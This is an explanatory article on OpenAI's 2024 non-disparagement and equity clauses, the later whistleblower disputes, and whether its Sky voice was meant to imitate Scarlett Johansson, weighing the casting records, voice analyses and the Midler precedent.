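The two statements offered different remedies. On 18 May Altman promised not to cancel equity, but he did not release anyone from a promise to stay silent. On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers, release former employees who had already signed it, and notify them. The second remedy helped far more people. Someone who had signed in 2022 needed more than secure equity to speak, because OpenAI could still try to enforce their promise in court.

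In the messages, sent on 23 May, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told leavers they had to sign to keep their units. It wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised not to enforce non-solicitation terms.

OpenAI made one exception. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it said it would release people "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". This is fair in that former employees may want to keep the company's promise not to criticise them. But people usually get mutual terms by negotiating, and senior employees tend to have the most power to negotiate, so the exception could have kept some of the best-informed former employees silent. OpenAI did not publish the number of mutual agreements, and Bloomberg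 reported only that the release covered "a majority" of past staff.

### Whether the promises held

Former employees soon began to speak. On 24 May, a day after the messages went out, Jacob Hilton disclosed the ban on criticism and the clause that had kept it secret, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo and commented, "I guess that settles that," according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. The release therefore reached at least some people who had left years before. Such posts cannot confirm that it reached everyone, because a person still bound by the secrecy clause could not safely say so.

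In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism over such risks, and not to retaliate by interfering with vested equity. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that, in the view of some staff, Microsoft had not properly tested a new version of GPT-4 before adding it to Bing. Microsoft denied this at the time.

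Platformer thought the agreements might explain why the charges were so thin, but by June OpenAI had promised to release most former staff from the non-disparagement clause. Ordinary confidentiality is a better explanation, because someone free to call a company reckless may still have no right to publish the internal documents that would prove it. In reply to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its record on safe systems and welcomed debate about the technology.

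In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about other terms in OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the government pays for useful tips. US law forbids companies to obstruct reports to the SEC. Removing the non-disparagement clause would not have fixed either problem, since an employee can go to a regulator without criticising anyone in public. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and pointed to the changes it had made in May.

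The senators who asked about OpenAI's computing power that month also asked whether it would enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would give up other ways to punish critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. Altman replied on X on 1 August that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that gave it a right to cancel vested equity. This was more candid than his apology because he now acknowledged that OpenAI had held that right, though he repeated that it had never used it. The company had already dealt with part of the tender-offer problem. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI would let current and former staff sell on equal terms.

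In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which protects employees who report problems inside the company or to government agencies. The signatories of the June letter had argued that employees should also be able to go public with confidential information about risks when there was no adequate process for reporting them, which few companies would readily agree to.

OpenAI's critics have since seemed much less afraid of the old clause. In the autumn of 2026, the three dismissed safety researchers and David Robinson criticised the company under their own names. According to NPR, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of sensitive information, not disparagement.

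## Whether the Sky voice was meant to imitate Scarlett Johansson

Johansson complained in a statement on 20 May 2024, which *Scarlett Johansson reacts to OpenAI using similar voice to hers* (Bernabe and Thompson, 2024) quotes almost in full. She said Altman had offered in September 2023 to hire her as the voice of ChatGPT, telling her she could "bridge the gap between tech companies and creatives" and that people would find her voice comforting. She declined for personal reasons. Two days before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, Altman contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider, but the demonstration went ahead before they could talk.

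Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice "so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. She took Altman's post, "her", as a hint that the resemblance was deliberate. Her lawyers wrote two letters asking OpenAI exactly how it had made Sky. She said the company then "reluctantly agreed" to withdraw the voice.

Scarlett Johansson's statement doesn't allege that OpenAI used recordings of her, though many readers took her to mean that the company had copied her voice after she refused to lend it. Whether OpenAI used her recordings is a separate question from whether Sky sounds like her, and from whether anyone at the company intended the resemblance. Intention is the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on what a few people at OpenAI wanted and what they told each other.

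### How OpenAI cast the voice

OpenAI wrote that it worked with independent casting directors and producers from early 2023. Together they drew up criteria for the voices, such as a warm, charismatic tone and "an approachable voice that inspires trust". The company gave these dates:

- 10 May 2023: The casting agency issued a call for actors and received over 400 submissions in under a week.
- Later in May: The casting team shortlisted 14 actors, then presented its favourites to OpenAI, which chose five.
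- June and July: The five actors recorded their voices in San Francisco.
- 11 September: Altman spoke to Johansson and her team about becoming a sixth voice. She declined through her agent a week later.
- 25 September: OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky, in ChatGPT.
- 10 May 2024: Altman told Johansson's team about the coming launch of GPT-4o and asked whether she might join as "a future additional voice".

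If these dates are right, OpenAI did not create Sky to replace Johansson, because it had finished recording Sky's actress before it asked Johansson. By May 2024, ChatGPT users had been able to choose Sky for almost eight months, and at least one of them had noticed the likeness. In *What is your favorite chatGPT Voice?*, on OpenAI's own forum, mreime (2023) answered, "Scarlett Johansson! Eh, I mean, 'Sky'!" Altman's post can't have prompted that comparison, because he wrote it six months later.

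The Washington Post checked OpenAI's chronology against documents and recordings, and interviewed casting directors and the Sky actress's agent, for an article reprinted in the Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45, and did not ask for anyone like Johansson. The agent, who spoke anonymously to protect her client's safety, said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her*. Reporters heard brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

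This is good evidence for the order of events and that a different actress recorded the voice, but it is weaker evidence about what OpenAI intended. OpenAI chose which documents to share, and a casting team that wanted a soundalike could have picked one from 400 auditions without telling the actress why.

Jang told the Post that she had made Murati the sole decision-maker on the voices, and that Altman was travelling during much of the casting and was not closely involved. Murati had denied any connection with the film before Johansson spoke out. "I actually had to go and listen to Scarlett Johansson's voice," she said in an NPR interview, quoted in Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). If Murati didn't know Johansson's voice when she chose Sky, she can't have chosen it for the resemblance. Outsiders can't check her account, and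 even if it is true, the people who narrowed the choices for her could still have had the film in mind.

The casting records also cover only 2023. Johansson objected after hearing the GPT-4o demonstration, and OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the actors did additional work for that model's voice. An audition tape from 2023 can't show what directions the actress received for the later work, or how OpenAI's engineers tuned the result.

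### How OpenAI's explanation changed

Whenever it addressed the subject, OpenAI denied imitating Johansson. Its explanation for pausing Sky and its account of its contact with her changed over several days.

| Date | What OpenAI or Altman said | What the statement left out |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May, on X | OpenAI had "heard questions" about how it chose the voices, "especially Sky", and was working to pause it. | The talks with Johansson's team, which had begun on 15 May |
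| 19 May, blog post | Sky was not an imitation of Johansson and belonged to a different actress. | Altman's two approaches to Johansson, and the talks |
| 20 May, Altman's statement | OpenAI never meant Sky to resemble Johansson and had cast the actress "before any outreach" to her. | When and how often he had approached her, and why he posted "her" |
| 22 May, updated blog post | Altman approached her on 11 September 2023 and 10 May 2024, and talks with her team began on 15 May. | The lawyers' letters, and the "her" post |

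Neowin quotes the first message, which gives the impression that OpenAI was responding to curious users. Users had indeed been asking about the voice, but so had Johansson's team. When Grantham-Philips (2024) covered the pause for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says chatbot voice is ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’*, OpenAI would not explain further why it was withdrawing a voice that it defended.

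Companies often keep quiet about discussions with another side's lawyers, and OpenAI may have done the same here. But it wasn't protecting Johansson's privacy, because it named her in its blog post the same day to deny imitating her.

Altman issued his own statement only after Johansson's, according to Grantham-Philips (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'*. His one-sentence apology was for OpenAI's communication with her: "We are sorry to Ms. Johansson that we didn't communicate better." He didn't say whether the company should have told her about Sky in September, waited for her answer in May or replied differently to her lawyers. He did not apologise for the resemblance, for asking again after she had refused, for his post on X or for what the first blog post omitted. He said OpenAI had paused Sky "out of respect" for her, which presents the decision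 as a courtesy.

Altman had accepted personal blame for the equity provision two days earlier, but his apology to Johansson did not admit that OpenAI had done anything wrong in making Sky. One would expect such a narrow apology if the casting was innocent, so it isn't evidence of imitation. By a conference later that month, he was apologising for a misunderstanding among listeners, saying, "It's not her voice. It's not supposed to be. I'm sorry for the confusion."

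### Whether the voices sound alike

NPR asked speech researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky's voice with Scarlett Johansson's, and Central Florida Public Media carried NPR's report as *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). The team, led by the computer scientist Visar Berisha, used several AI models designed to score how similar voices are. They compared Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of around 600 professional actresses.

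Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were. In a group of 600, roughly a dozen were at least as close, and the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer. The researchers also estimated the length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) that would produce each voice, and got identical lengths for Sky and Johansson. But Sky was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive than Johansson was in *Her*, and Johansson was a little breathier. Berisha called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

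The resemblance people heard was therefore real. But the ranking also suggests that a resemblance this close can easily arise by accident, since nobody supposes that OpenAI was imitating Keri Russell. The software score also doesn't measure how often ordinary listeners would mistake one voice for the other. Jang, who had spent many hours listening to the actress who voiced Sky, thought that Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, although both voices were breathy and husky. The actress said that people who knew her closely had never made the comparison. But people who know a voice well notice what is distinctive about it, so neither account is a good guide to what a stranger would hear.

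Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, compared Johansson's real voice with Sky and found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024). He judged it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her voice, but added that only OpenAI knew whether it had used her voice in training. Together with the actress's voice test, his result makes it very probable that OpenAI did not use recordings of Johansson. It doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted a soundalike, because a hired soundalike would also register as a different person.

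### Why intention matters in US law

The main precedent for Johansson's complaint is the Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988). In the 1980s, according to the opinion, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler's manager whether she would perform in a car commercial, and he said she wasn't interested. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backup singers, and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record".

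California's statute against the unauthorised commercial use of a person's voice didn't cover Midler's claim, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court let her sue under judge-made common law instead. It held that sellers commit a tort, or civil wrong, when a professional singer's distinctive voice is widely known and "is deliberately imitated in order to sell a product", but it declined to make every vocal imitation in advertising unlawful. At trial, company officials conceded that Hedwig had been told to imitate Midler, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The singer Tom Waits later won a $2.6 million jury award against the snack maker Frito-Lay over an imitation of his raspy voice, in a case that also reached the Ninth Circuit.

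Under *Midler*, OpenAI could not defeat a claim just by showing that another actress voiced Sky. Johansson would have to show deliberate imitation. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that she might have a strong case. However, Ford's agency hired Hedwig after Midler refused and explicitly told her to imitate Midler. OpenAI cast its actress before it approached Johansson, and nobody has produced an instruction to imitate Johansson. A court would also have to decide whether a rule from a case about a famous singer protects an actress's speaking voice.

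The judges in *Midler* reasoned that the agency would not have asked Midler to sing if it did not value her voice. Johansson could make the same argument, because Altman approached her twice. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that these approaches and Altman's "her" tweet counted against OpenAI. If the company did not intend to evoke Johansson, he asked, "Why are you reaching out to her two days before?"

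OpenAI's explanation that Altman was inviting Johansson to add a voice later is plausible. Three days was hardly enough time to record one for the launch, and a company hiding an imitation would take a risk by offering Johansson's own voice alongside it. But Altman might also have noticed the likeness and wanted her consent before showing Sky to a much larger audience. That would mean he knew about the resemblance by May 2024, but it would not show that anyone had sought it in 2023.

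Altman's post also has an innocent explanation. *Her* and the GPT-4o launch were both about talking to an AI assistant, so he could have been referring to the film's idea and not to Johansson. He had called the film "prophetic", and Fortune (2024) noted that he named it as his favourite in September 2023, the month Sky came out. Still, he posted its title eight months after trying to hire Johansson, and he should have expected people to connect the two.

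### Sky and Johansson since 2024

OpenAI said it was pausing Sky, but the voice has not returned to ChatGPT's main list. In July 2024 the company began a limited release of its new voice mode with four preset voices, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the system would block any output that differed from those voices. OpenAI added five more voices in September, when OODA Loop noted that Sky was missing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page current in late 2026, still lists the four voices that launched with Sky in 2023.

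OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the company's latest voice system was "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation" and had safeguards against imitating real people. These safeguards can stop a model from drifting into somebody's voice during a conversation, but they don't prevent the problem Johansson raised, which was a company choosing a preset voice that resembles someone famous.

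In July 2024, Johansson explained her refusal more fully, telling The New York Times that the role "went against my core values" and that she thought it would be strange for her children, according to Mouriquand's *Scarlett Johansson hits out at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2024). She had told only her husband about the offer. She called for US legislation on AI in February 2025 after a video using her likeness went viral, and in January 2026 she joined hundreds of artists in a campaign against AI companies' unlicensed use of creative work, as reported in TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*.

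The claim that OpenAI copied Johansson after she refused has persisted despite the Post's findings. In August 2026, the TechRadar opinion piece *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked* described Sky as an "impersonation" and said Altman had "pushed on" with the voice after Johansson declined.

### The missing evidence about intention

Most of the evidence that Sky was meant to imitate Johansson concerns Altman, while most of the evidence against it concerns the people who cast the voice. Nobody has shown that he passed his enthusiasm for the film on to them. NPR reported in May 2024 that it was still unknown whether he had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration.

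Altman's messages to Murati, Jang and the casting team in the spring of 2023 would be the most direct evidence of intent. The team's notes on the 14 shortlisted actors might show why it favoured this actress, and whether anyone remarked on the likeness before Sky launched. The instructions given to the actress and engineers in 2024 matter most for the GPT-4o version. OpenAI had also hired a film director to help develop ChatGPT's personality, and the director's notes could show whether the assistant's manner was modelled on the character in *Her*. Johansson's lawyers asked OpenAI in writing how it had made Sky, and any written reply would show what the company told someone who could sue.
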